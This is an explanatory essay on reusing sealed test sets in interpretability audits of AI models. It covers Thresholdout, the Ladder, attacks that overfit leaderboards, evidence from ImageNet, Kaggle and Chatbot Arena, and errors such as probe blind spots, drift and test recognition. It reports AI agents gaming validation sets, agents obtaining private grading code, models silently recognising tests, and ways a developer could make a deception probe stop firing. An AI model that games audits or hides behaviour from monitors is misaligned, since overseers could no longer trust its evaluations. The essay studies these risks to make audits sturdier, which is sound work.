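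In an interpretability audit, the open items serve as the training set and the sealed items as the holdout; the model's own training data has no role. If a probe fires on 9% of the open items and 10% of the sealed ones, the developer receives the open-item figure of 9% and uses none of the budget. If it fires on 3% of the open items and 10% of the sealed ones, the developer receives a noisy version of the 10% and loses one unit. The budget therefore limits how many times candidates can overfit to the open items, not how many times the developer can consult the sealed ones. A failed candidate uses none of the budget if the open items had already shown the failure.

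An auditor with a small set can use this idea without the noise. SparseValidate, which limits how often validation may fail, can be used to report only whether the open and sealed rates agree. By Dwork and colleagues' rule of thumb, 1,000 items and a tolerance of 10 points allow 20 such checks and three disagreements. After a disagreement, the developer receives no corrected score but can still investigate using new open items.

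The theorem also works with an estimate from any source, not just the training average. Rogers and colleagues build on this in Guess and Check, a method in which the analyst supplies an estimate with a margin of error. If the holdout supports the guess, the method releases it unchanged. If not, it releases a rounded holdout value and requires stronger evidence for later guesses. The analyst doesn't have to limit the number of questions in advance. In their tests, this beat fresh splits of the data even at modest sample sizes. A developer facing an audit could likewise predict a candidate's firing rate and ask only whether the sealed items support the prediction.

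### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where people care mainly about the best result so far. In an audit, the auditor keeps a record of the lowest firing rate announced and computes each new candidate's rate on the sealed items. If the new rate is below the record by more than a margin η, the auditor rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and announces it as the new record. Otherwise the auditor repeats the old record, and the developer learns only that the candidate was not clearly better.

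A record that falls in steps of at least η can change only about 1/η times, however many candidates the developer submits. Listing the rounds in which it changed, with the new values, takes roughly (1/η) log *k* bits. For a score to be accurate to within about η, the counting bound requires η²*n* to be at least of that size. Solving for η gives the Ladder's error, up to a constant:

error ≈ (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3)

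Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below about (log *k* / *n*)^(1/2), even for candidates fixed in advance. Making scores ten times as precise takes about 1,000 times as many items under the cube-root bound, compared with 100 times under the square-root bound. Blum and Hardt left open whether the Ladder's true error is closer to the square-root bound.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simplified the rule to announcing the best score so far at a fixed precision. Zheng's inequality requires about 12,500 items for 20 submissions, a precision of 10 points and 95% confidence, which is far more than so few submissions need. If the auditor announces the record in steps of five points, the record can take only 21 values and can never rise, which leaves about 138 billion possible histories over 20 rounds. The number of items required grows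 with the logarithm of the number of histories, so about 2,600 items are enough to keep every announced record within 10 points of the truth.

The Ladder suits a developer who is trying to reduce one flaw to an acceptable level and will stop once a model passes. It is less useful for a series of products. Once the lowest rate recorded so far is 4%, a new model with a rate of 12% gets the same reply as one with a rate of 5%, and the developer can't tell which would fail the audit.

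Choosing η in advance can be awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a parameter-free version. It compares the new submission with the best earlier one item by item, calculates the standard deviation *s* of the differences, and announces the new score only if the improvement is greater than *s*/√*n*. This resembles a significance test at the 15% level, but Blum and Hardt call it mainly heuristic, since it doesn't account for adaptivity or the number of tests.

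Zheng showed how to defeat it. A contestant submits answers that are half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each new submission. If both answers change from wrong to right, the score improves by 2/*n*. Two changed answers give a standard deviation of about √(2/*n*), so the test requires an improvement of only about 1.4/*n*, and the contestant learns that both new answers are right. Audits are safer with a fixed margin, because two candidates retrained from the same saved copy may also differ on very few items.

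### Several accounts and several scores

The Ladder's guarantee applies to one record. A contestant with *M* accounts can keep *M* records and combine the information from them, and Zheng's error bound then grows to (*M* log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). With a new account for every submission, the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard. In an AI company, the accounts might correspond to separate teams or model families whose developers share what they learn from one sealed audit. With two such accounts, Zheng's requirement rises from 12,500 items to about 23,200. The auditor should therefore keep a single record for the whole company.

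A similar problem arises when an audit reports on several properties. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks whose users may weight several criteria as they like. Suppose one candidate sets off the deception detector on 10% of items and the sandbagging detector on 90%, a second sets off each on 40%, and a third has the first candidate's rates reversed. Each is the best under some weighting, so each could set a record and reveal something about the items. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed still grows only with log *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log *k*, the number of items needed grows with √*k*, as it does for an analyst who sees a noisy score for everything. This holds even if the benchmark announces only the winner.

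Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. They built random "routers" that send each question to one of two models, submitted thousands of them, and combined the ones that received favorable feedback. When the benchmark reported the full profile of every router that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria, in 95% of trials the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on new ones. When it reported only new records on a single overall score, this happened in 48.5% of trials. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, so these rates are weak evidence of what would happen with 20 consultations. The results still suggest that an auditor should fix in advance how to combine the detectors into one result, and should not publish a profile for each candidate.

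Blum and Hardt thought the Ladder might explain why ordinary reuse often does little harm, because developers who react only to clear improvements over their previous best behave much as if they were using the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi argue that this explanation weakens when there are many ways to be best, which is the usual situation for a company watching dozens of features inside a model.

### A simulated attack on a sealed audit

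Mittal and Gupta (2026) compared several of these defenses in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. They propose rewarding a learning agent for improving its predictions on a sealed set of examples, and they wanted to know whether the agent could earn reward without really improving. In their attack, the agent sees only the scores the audit releases and uses them to choose its next change. The agent made 8,000 queries to a set of 200 items, and the researchers repeated the attack 20 times.

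They measured the gap between the improvement on reused items and on new ones, using a prediction error that runs from zero to about 4.6. They set a validity threshold of 1.64, which matches their formula for the sampling error of 8,000 models fixed in advance.

| How the audit released scores | Average gap | Runs in which the gap exceeded 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
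| Score on a fresh subsample each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| The Ladder | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| A single release | 0 | 0 of 20 |

The exact scores let the agent fake an improvement of about 70% of the scale. Fresh subsamples kept the gap below the threshold of 1.37, but that threshold is still 30% of the scale, an error no auditor would accept. The threshold is this high because 200 items are too few to measure 8,000 models precisely, even without adaptivity.

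The zeros may overstate the protection, because this agent probably made changes too small to cross a rounding step or a Ladder margin and so received no useful feedback. An agent that knew the release rule could make larger changes. Blum and Hardt's test of the Ladder was tougher in this respect, because they adapted the coin-flip attack to combine only the submissions that had set a record. With 4,000 labels, the parameter-free Ladder's score still stayed within the error expected for random submissions. Each record makes the next one less likely, so the attacker collects only about log *k* useful submissions.

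Mittal and Gupta's attack also used far more queries per item than any plausible audit would. With exact scores and the same 8,000 queries, the agent beat the threshold in every run on sets of up to 800 items and in none on sets of 3,200 or more. At 800 items, that is ten queries per item, whereas consulting a 200-item audit twenty times is one query for every ten items.

### Which audit results the guarantees cover

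Both the transfer theorem and Thresholdout require results with low sensitivity, meaning that no single item can change them much. A probe's firing rate qualifies if the researchers fitted the probe and chose its threshold on other data, because replacing one of *n* items then changes the rate by at most 1/*n*. The share of transcripts that a judge model grades 6 or higher also qualifies if the judge grades each transcript separately. A feature's average activation qualifies only if the auditor caps each activation, because one extreme value could otherwise shift the average by any amount.

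Some common measures depend on fewer items than they seem to. One is how often a probe ranks a random deceptive item above a random honest one. If 20 of an audit's 1,000 items are deceptive, changing one of those 20 can move this figure by five percentage points. Jung and colleagues extend their theorem to such measures, but in this example the part of the error due to privacy loss is 50 times as large as for a firing rate. If the auditor reports the most suspicious transcript, one item can determine the result, and noise offers no practical protection.

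Noise is even harder to apply to an analyst's written account of why a model failed, because one vivid transcript can change the whole story and there is no number to add noise to. Similarly, one item may determine whether a connection appears in a circuit diagram, which maps the parts of a network that together produce a behavior. The auditor can still use such findings by turning them into yes/no questions. For example, the developer could draw the circuit from the open items, and the auditor could report only whether the sealed items produce a similar one. SparseValidate allows this because it counts answers, regardless of how much a single item can change them.

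### Whether a few hundred items are enough

A few hundred items are far too few for noisy scores. With 300 items and 20 scores, the formula for Gaussian noise gives a margin of error of more than 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. With 1,000 items, the margin is about 58 points. The next table compares how many items the proofs require for 20 consultations, an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence.

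| What the developer receives | Items that the proof requires |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 300 |
| The lowest rate so far, in five-point steps (the Ladder) | 2,600 |
| Every score, to a tenth of a point | 6,700 |
| Every score, with new items for each candidate | 6,700 |
| Every score, with Gaussian noise | 33,000 |
| Open-set scores and one noisy correction (Thresholdout) | 1.1 million |

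An error of 10 points is too large for the running example, in which the auditor wants to fail any candidate with a firing rate of 10% or more. Halving the error to five points multiplies most of these sizes by about four. For pass/fail verdicts, sharper inequalities then reduce the requirement to about 360 items, so the pass/fail rule is the only one in the table that achieves a useful precision with a few hundred items.

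The proofs require audits of these sizes, but smaller audits may do well in practice, as Thresholdout did with 10,000 rows. An auditor with 300 items might still round the scores or announce only clear improvements, since both have little downside and reduce what the developer can learn. But the auditor could not state a useful limit on the error. For a decision to release a model, it would be safer to keep the scores private and report only the verdict.

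## Whether real benchmark reuse overfits as badly as the theory allows

The item counts in the proofs are large enough to protect an auditor against any developer, including one who tries to reconstruct the sealed items. Most real developers are only trying to build a better model. Machine learning researchers have done the same for years, testing many models on the same public benchmarks and reading every score, so their results are evidence of how much damage ordinary reuse does. If it did as much as the theorems permit, those scores should be mostly meaningless by now.

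### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost a decade on two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They commonly tuned their models on the same images that produced the final score. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to measure how much this had inflated the scores, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection behind the original benchmark, and two of the researchers labeled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals, and paid crowd workers to check them. They then ran published models spanning a decade on the new sets.

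Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equal to about five years of progress. For any one model, the drop has three possible parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = (inflation from reuse) + (difference between the two populations of images) + (sampling error)

Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point at most, so it cannot explain a drop of 11. To separate inflation from a difference in the images, Recht and colleagues compared models with one another. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if tuning had inflated their scores, their gains should have shrunk on new images. Instead the gains grew. Each extra point on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The rankings also barely changed.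 The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell to third, half a point or less behind the new leader.

Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images. They tested this by building three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labeled. The versions differed in how readily crowd workers had agreed that a photograph showed its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version that matched it best, 3.2 points lower on a version that required more agreement, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most agreement.

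The study could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, a kind of overfitting that would leave the rankings and the gains unchanged. Ruling this out would take a second random sample from exactly the same population, and nobody had kept one for either benchmark.

The preserved rankings are less reassuring for an audit than for a leaderboard. A leaderboard only has to rank models correctly, so an 11-point drop for every model does little harm. An audit compares one candidate with a fixed pass line. If an auditor replaces the sealed items with ones that are slightly easier or harder for the detector to catch, the candidate's score may cross the line even though the model hasn't changed. On ImageNet, a small choice about which pictures to include moved scores far more than years of reuse appear to have done.

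### What 120 Kaggle competitions showed

Kaggle competitions provide the random second sample that ImageNet lacked. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which produces the scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants adapted to the public part but received no feedback from the private part, so the gap between the scores directly estimates adaptive overfitting.

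The closest analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. Results were more mixed among the top 10% of submissions, where adaptation should be strongest. In two of the four competitions with the most submissions, this group's public and private scores differed by about one point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

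A finer test did find signs of adaptation. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce gaps as large as the real ones. In most of the four competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would explain. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as adaptation would produce. However, the calculation assumes that submissions are independent, which they were not, and with test sets this large even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance. Some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to change which submissions scored well.

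The results were far from the worst case. One of the four, a speech recognition contest, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test items, yet its top entries did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones. On a yes/no task of that size, a single attacker who controlled every submission could use the coin-flip method to reach a public score of about 99% with no knowledge of the task. Such an attack was much harder in the real contest, which had more than two possible answers and many teams that did not pool their results.

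Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, and these matter more for audits than the rest. One did not split its public and private items properly at random. Another had about 4,000 items, but all were brain recordings from just seven people. A third had only 90 public items, and the last two had only 209 and 100 private items. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these gaps as adaptive overfitting, partly because small samples can produce large gaps by chance. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum but say a reliable recommendation needs broader study. An audit with a few hundred items would resemble the small competitions, and one with thousands of scenarios written from seven templates might resemble the brain-recording competition. But the 10,000 figure comes from competitions with at least 1,000 submissions, so an audit consulted 20 times may need far fewer items.

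*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of the platform's first 15 years, similarly found that public and private scores generally move in parallel over a competition, though both can vary widely.

There are individual exceptions. In a contest with nearly 2,000 participants to detect the Higgs boson in particle physics data, one team held first place on the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score. The team's public results show a sharp peak that is missing from its private results. Most contestants do not work like this, and an average over thousands of submissions is little guide to the few who do. An audit has only one developer, so the risk of overfitting depends on how that developer behaves.

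### Why reuse did so little harm

Recht and colleagues offered two explanations. The first, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers behave as if they were using the Ladder. The second is that the models people build in practice may be so similar that there are far fewer distinct candidates than submissions.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often pairs of models drawn from 66 ImageNet classifiers were both right or both wrong about the same image. Pairs agreed in this sense on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. Similar models tend to score too high or too low together, so testing another one adds little to the chance that some score is badly off. By the usual calculation, 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within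 one percentage point, as long as nobody has used the images to choose the models. Allowing for similarity raises that number of models about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also proved that similarity can help when each model depends on earlier scores, but only if a modest number of models can represent all those that might have been tested.

The measure used for ImageNet would exaggerate the similarity of successive audit candidates, because most audit items don't set off the detector. If two unrelated candidates each set it off on 100 of 1,000 items, they would agree on about 82% of all items, but only about ten items would set it off for both. Near-copies would share most of their 100, so it would be better to compare only the items that set off the detector.

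Another explanation is that successful methods can be described briefly. Bertran and colleagues tested this with AI research agents, which have the advantage that a fresh one has no memory of earlier work. One agent searched for good models on eight tasks, making up to several hundred attempts on each and seeing its validation score every time. A second agent then wrote a very short description of each successful method. A third received only that description and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model. With 32 tokens of description, the third agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough and eight were too few.

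A method that fits into 32 tokens has little room for details about particular validation items, and the first agent's scores on the validation data stayed close to its scores on data it had never touched, on all eight tasks. The fix for a failed audit might be just as short, such as "add honesty training about sales", which limits how closely it can follow the audit items. But a method for hiding deception from a probe could be equally short. A fresh team could repeat that method and get another false pass, so Bertran and colleagues' test can expose fitting to the items but not detector error.

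Mania and colleagues mention another explanation, which other researchers had proposed. Overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers, because a score then reveals less about which answer is right. On this account, ImageNet's 1,000 classes protected it. An audit whose detector either fires or does not gets no such protection, because it has only two possible answers.

### Private tries and published winners

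Critics of leaderboards have found larger distortions, mostly from a different cause. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose.

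To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary chance variation. A company that published only the higher score would still have moved up four places without any improvement in its model. If 27 identical models had independent errors of this size, the best would score about 21 points too high on average. Two versions that differed scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

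This is the selection effect that appears when a developer keeps the best of several candidates, and it does not require reused items. Arena users type new prompts all the time, so there is no fixed set to overfit. Correcting for the number of tests would handle the effect if that number were public. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, forbid withdrawals, and limit how many private versions a company may test at once. A reserved audit would have the same weakness if staff could run it informally on several checkpoints and send only the most promising one for the official verdict, so every run, including trial runs, has to count as a consultation.

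Versions of one model resemble each other, so 27 private tries inflate a score less than 27 independent ones would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that the 27 tries need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the versions are. Their method does not cover versions that a company designs in response to earlier scores, as usually happens in an audit loop.

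Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to distinguish from chance, even assuming no selection. Sampling error alone made the order of adjacent models almost meaningless, and hidden selection could matter only for the other three pairs.

One of their side results applies to audits that combine several tests. They studied a score that averages two benchmarks equally, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. The smaller benchmark had 8.6% of the questions but caused about 91% of the sampling error. If an audit equally averaged a deception test with 2,000 items and a sandbagging test with 100, and results varied equally from item to item in both, the 100 sandbagging items would cause about 95% of the sampling error. An auditor who quoted the total of 2,100 items would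 greatly overstate the audit's precision.

Singh and colleagues report a further distortion that holdout theory would not count as an error. They trained models on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate set of similar prompts. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The improvement carried over to prompts the models had never seen, so it was not adaptive overfitting. The models had learned what scores well on this kind of test, and training on open audit items could have the same effect.

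### Automated search under pressure

The ImageNet and Kaggle results come from people, who work slowly and tend to try sensible things. AI agents can run the same loop hundreds of times and can be told to get the highest score possible.

Bertran and colleagues tried to make their agents overfit by telling them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs" and letting them read the individual validation examples. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels that rewarded memorizing. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. When fresh agents tried to repeat the work from 128-token descriptions, the false gains disappeared. Using failure to reproduce as the sign of overfitting flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the 64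 others.

This experiment changed the agents' instructions and access together, so we can't tell which caused the damage. The agents that saw only scores or one-bit verdicts were given a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches. The study didn't test an agent with such limited access under strong pressure to win, which is the position of a developer facing a reserved audit.

The forest-cover experiments by Sun and colleagues come closer, because their loop kept changes that did well on the evaluation set. The loop had 200 rounds, with up to eight proposed changes in each, and the researchers ran it 30 times for each size of evaluation set and each rule for accepting changes. The table gives results for 2,000 evaluation examples. A false change is one that brought no improvement on 50,000 other examples. The totals of accepted changes are rounded.

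| Rule for accepting a change | False changes among those accepted | Real improvement, in points | Overstatement of the final improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of the eight if it gains at all | 75 of 390 (19%) | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Search with a group of the best programs so far | 89 of 429 (21%) | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Require a 5% significance test for each change | 4 of 192 (2%) | 6.45 | 0.31 |
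| Divide the 5% among all 1,600 possible tests | 0 of 39 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 0 of 96 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

This result supports both sides. Under the loosest rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were judged worthless. Yet the reused examples overstated the final improvement by less than half a point out of seven. With the same number of queries and examples, the coin-flip attack could raise a score from 50% to about 76%. Most of the worthless changes must have had almost no effect, so together they did little harm. Some may have been tiny improvements that 50,000 examples were too few to confirm.

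The experiment also gives little evidence about adaptive dependence, the one mechanism that only reuse can produce. An ordinary significance test, with no allowance for repeated testing or adaptation, removed most of the false changes. Dividing the allowed error rate among 1,600 tests removed the rest, even though that correction ignores adaptation. The false changes probably came mainly from accepting any gain, however small. REUSE outperformed the divided test by accepting more good changes. With 10,000 examples, that advantage shrank to about 0.3 points, and the group search still accepted false changes about 14% of the time.

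Mistaken acceptances are much more harmful in an audit than in a forest-cover program, because the company may release a bad candidate, while a loop that accepts a useless change can still improve on it in the next round. The margin below the 10% firing rate in the earlier examples serves the same purpose as the significance test here.

Many people who build self-improving AI systems do not run the check that would reveal overfitting. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving. Only 60% of the studies evaluated the result on tasks that had not been used to select changes, and only 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns of the loop. When people coded a random sample by hand, the first figure was only 45%. The lack of reported overfitting in these studies is therefore weak evidence that none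 occurred.

### How private test servers limit reuse

Competition hosts have always had safeguards against misuse of the test data. In the standard Kaggle setup, as Roelofs and colleagues describe it, contestants receive all the test items without the answers and submit predictions for all of them. The host shuffles the public and private items together, so contestants shouldn't know which are which.

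Blum and Hardt add that Kaggle limits how often a contestant may submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. The limit on submissions probably matters more, because Blum and Hardt's coin-flip attack works with very coarse scores but needs many submissions. In some newer competitions, Kaggle also withholds the test items. According to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a chapter from a guide to Kaggle, contestants see only a few examples, and the server substitutes the real test set when they submit.

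The final split protects the result only if contestants cannot search it by submitting many entries. On DrivenData, another host, entrants learned in the forum thread *Will there be a hidden private test set* that the host would automatically pick each entrant's best-performing submission. One entrant objected that more submissions would mean more chances to win, for example by changing only the random seed. The host's limit of three submissions a day slows this search but does not prevent it. An auditor with a final set of items should ask the developer to name one candidate before opening the set.

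ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests leading AI models on its ARC-AGI puzzles. It publishes some tasks for development and withholds two other sets. It uses the Semi-Private set to test commercial models. Those tasks have to pass through the companies' servers, so ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain any data, but it still expects some leakage over time. It uses the Private set, which very few people can access, to rank entries in its competition.

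The organization deals with adaptation mostly by limiting contact with its evaluations. In its testing policy, it describes them as "Not a Development Tool" and tells companies not to expect to optimize repeatedly using its feedback. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. For community entries on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points.

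In ARC Prize's Kaggle contest (2025), the live leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private set, and the organizers reported results on a separate Private set once, after the contest closed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) gives the same rules. Entrants can therefore iterate for months, but the final ranking depends on a single evaluation on fresh tasks.

An interpretability audit would often be semi-private in this sense. The auditor has to run the items through the candidate to obtain its activations, and if this happens on the developer's hardware, the developer could record the items. The audit also has to be kept secret from the models. According to OpenAI, some of its agents obtained private grading code from the company's research computers in July 2026, so keeping grading code on an internal machine is not enough to make it secret.

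A small private set provides little evidence about overfitting. The organizers of MS MARCO, a search engine benchmark, checked for overfitting by running submissions to a public leaderboard on 45 extra queries. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the top public entry came third or fourth on average on these queries, depending on the scoring method. But with so few extra queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, the entry's rank varied widely between resamplings, so its fall could be due to overfitting or chance. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) showed that even the Ladder can fail badly on small samples.

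When a test has few items, a system's behavior may be more informative than its score. One 2026 contest tested each entry on 50 public and 50 private neural networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the entrant marius_binner noted that one submission used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, and it suggests that the program treated the public networks as special cases. An auditor could similarly compare a candidate's behavior on open and sealed items, for instance by checking whether its answers are noticeably more careful on the open ones.

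### Which case an audit loop resembles

These benchmarks measured how well systems classify images, answer questions or please voters. None of them was an interpretability audit, so any conclusion about audits is an argument by analogy.

An audit is much safer than any of these benchmarks in one respect, which is that it is reused far less. Twenty consultations on 1,000 items amount to one for every 50 items, while the speech contest had nearly eight submissions for every item. Training a new candidate is expensive, so a developer cannot try thousands of variations against the sealed set. Even a perfect coin-flip attacker with 20 full scores could gain only about 4.5 points on a yes/no test of 1,000 items, and the people and agents in these studies gained far less than such an attacker could. If the audit gives only verdicts and closes once a candidate passes, the attack is impossible. For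 an ordinary developer, then, adaptation to the items is likely to cause less trouble than the sampling error of a single consultation.

Audits may fare worse than these benchmarks because they have fewer items. ImageNet had 50,000 items and the largest Kaggle contests had hundreds of thousands. The Kaggle contests whose public and private scores disagreed were those with a few hundred items or fewer. At a firing rate of 10%, the rate measured in a 300-item audit has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, so a lucky sample can distort the result as much as considerable adaptation can.

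An AI company also has less reason than a Kaggle contestant to guard against overfitting. A contestant who overfits loses when the private scores appear, whereas a company that overfits to a reserved audit gets to release its model and may never find out unless someone later tests the model on fresh items. In this respect, a company under commercial pressure is closer to Meta with its 27 private versions than to the average contestant.

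Automated search could remove the protection that high cost provides. A company may soon have agents that propose hundreds of training changes and test each on a small model. Using the company's own items for those trials would leave the sealed audit unaffected. But if each trial may query the sealed items because the small models "do not count", the company could record 20 official consultations while making thousands, and the audit would resemble the forest-cover loop.

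Benchmarks and interpretability audits may differ most in what it takes to succeed. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that in Kaggle competitions it is easier to make genuine progress than to overfit substantially. Someone who wants a higher score on unseen photographs has no easy alternative to building a model that recognizes photographs better. A developer who wants a deception detector to fire less often can either remove the deception or change the activations that the detector reads, and the benchmark results give no evidence that removing the deception is easier.

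## Errors that no limit on consultations can remove

Limits on consultations control sampling error, but no theorem guarantees that a model is honest when a deception probe detects nothing. Even if an auditor counts consultations carefully, the error from inferring honesty from the probe's result may be larger than the sampling error.

### A detector with a blind spot

Suppose a probe detects invented facts but not misleading omissions. A candidate invents facts on 8% of items and misleads by omission on another 4%. In the audit with 1,200 items and a pass line of 60 hits, the probe fires about 96 times and the candidate fails. The developer retrains, and the next candidate invents facts on 2% of items and misleads by omission on another 10%. The probe fires about 24 times, so this candidate passes, although both candidates deceive on 12% of items.

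More items would narrow the interval but leave it centered on the wrong value. The 95% interval for the second candidate's firing rate is about 1.1% to 2.9% with 1,000 items and 1.9% to 2.1% with 100,000, but the actual rate is 12%.

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) states the general problem as a theorem. Suppose a safe world and a harmful world produce audit records with the same distribution. A decision rule based only on the record then has the same probabilities in both worlds of releasing the system (*p*), holding it back (*q*), and abstaining (*r*). Releasing is an error in the harmful world, and holding back is an error in the safe one. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, at least one of these errors has a probability of (1 − *r*)/2 or more. For example, a rule that abstains 20% of the time is wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds.

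Behera and Payal point out that the argument is standard and that reusable holdouts solve a different problem. They built 272 matched pairs of simulated deployments. Nine decision rules, including one that reused a holdout, each gave the same answers for both deployments in every pair. The construction guaranteed that result, so the result doesn't show how often real audits face such a pair. A monitor could distinguish the two deployments only after it received fresh data on the harm itself. Similarly, an auditor whose probe misses omissions needs another kind of evidence, such as a behavioral test for them.

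### When the candidate recognizes a test

Holdout theory also assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest. If several items share a scenario, an auditor can allow for this by counting scenarios instead of items. It is harder to allow for a candidate that recognizes the items as a test and behaves differently because of it. The score may then be a poor measure of the candidate's behavior in deployment, even if it accurately measures behavior in tests.

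*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

To study this kind of silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test, 14.8% of answers to prompts from real users, and 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. How often a model recognizes an audit as a test therefore depends heavily on the type of item, and multiple-choice questions look like a poor choice.

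The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations using ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a method that translates activations into vocabulary, and activation oracles, but none did so reliably. They had built all the tools on the original model, which had never learned the sign, and naturally arising recognition might be easier to read. But they consider their setting an easy one because the model relied on obvious cues. For now, an auditor can't rely on a candidate's internals to confirm that it took the audit for real work.

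### What retraining does to a fixed probe

Retraining changes the activations that a probe was fitted to read, even when nobody is trying to affect the probe.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes for properties such as harmful requests and private information in two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan then froze the probes and tested them again after routine updates to the models, measuring AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Storing the model's weights at lower precision cut AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Light fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left AUC below 0.70 in about 14%. Large drops were about seven times as likely for the privacy probes as for the refusal probes, so one probe's stability is a poor guide to another's.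 Duan did not test a deception probe.

Retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance. The models mostly still represented the property, but in a direction the old probe no longer detected.

A probe that still ranks items correctly can produce wrong verdicts, because a verdict also depends on a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced each model with a later public version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes many more prompts over the threshold.

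At a false-alarm rate of 15%, a completely honest candidate would set off the detector about 180 times in the 1,200-item audit and fail by a wide margin. A shift in the other direction could let a deceptive candidate pass. Either way, the developer would probably attribute the result to the latest change to the training recipe.

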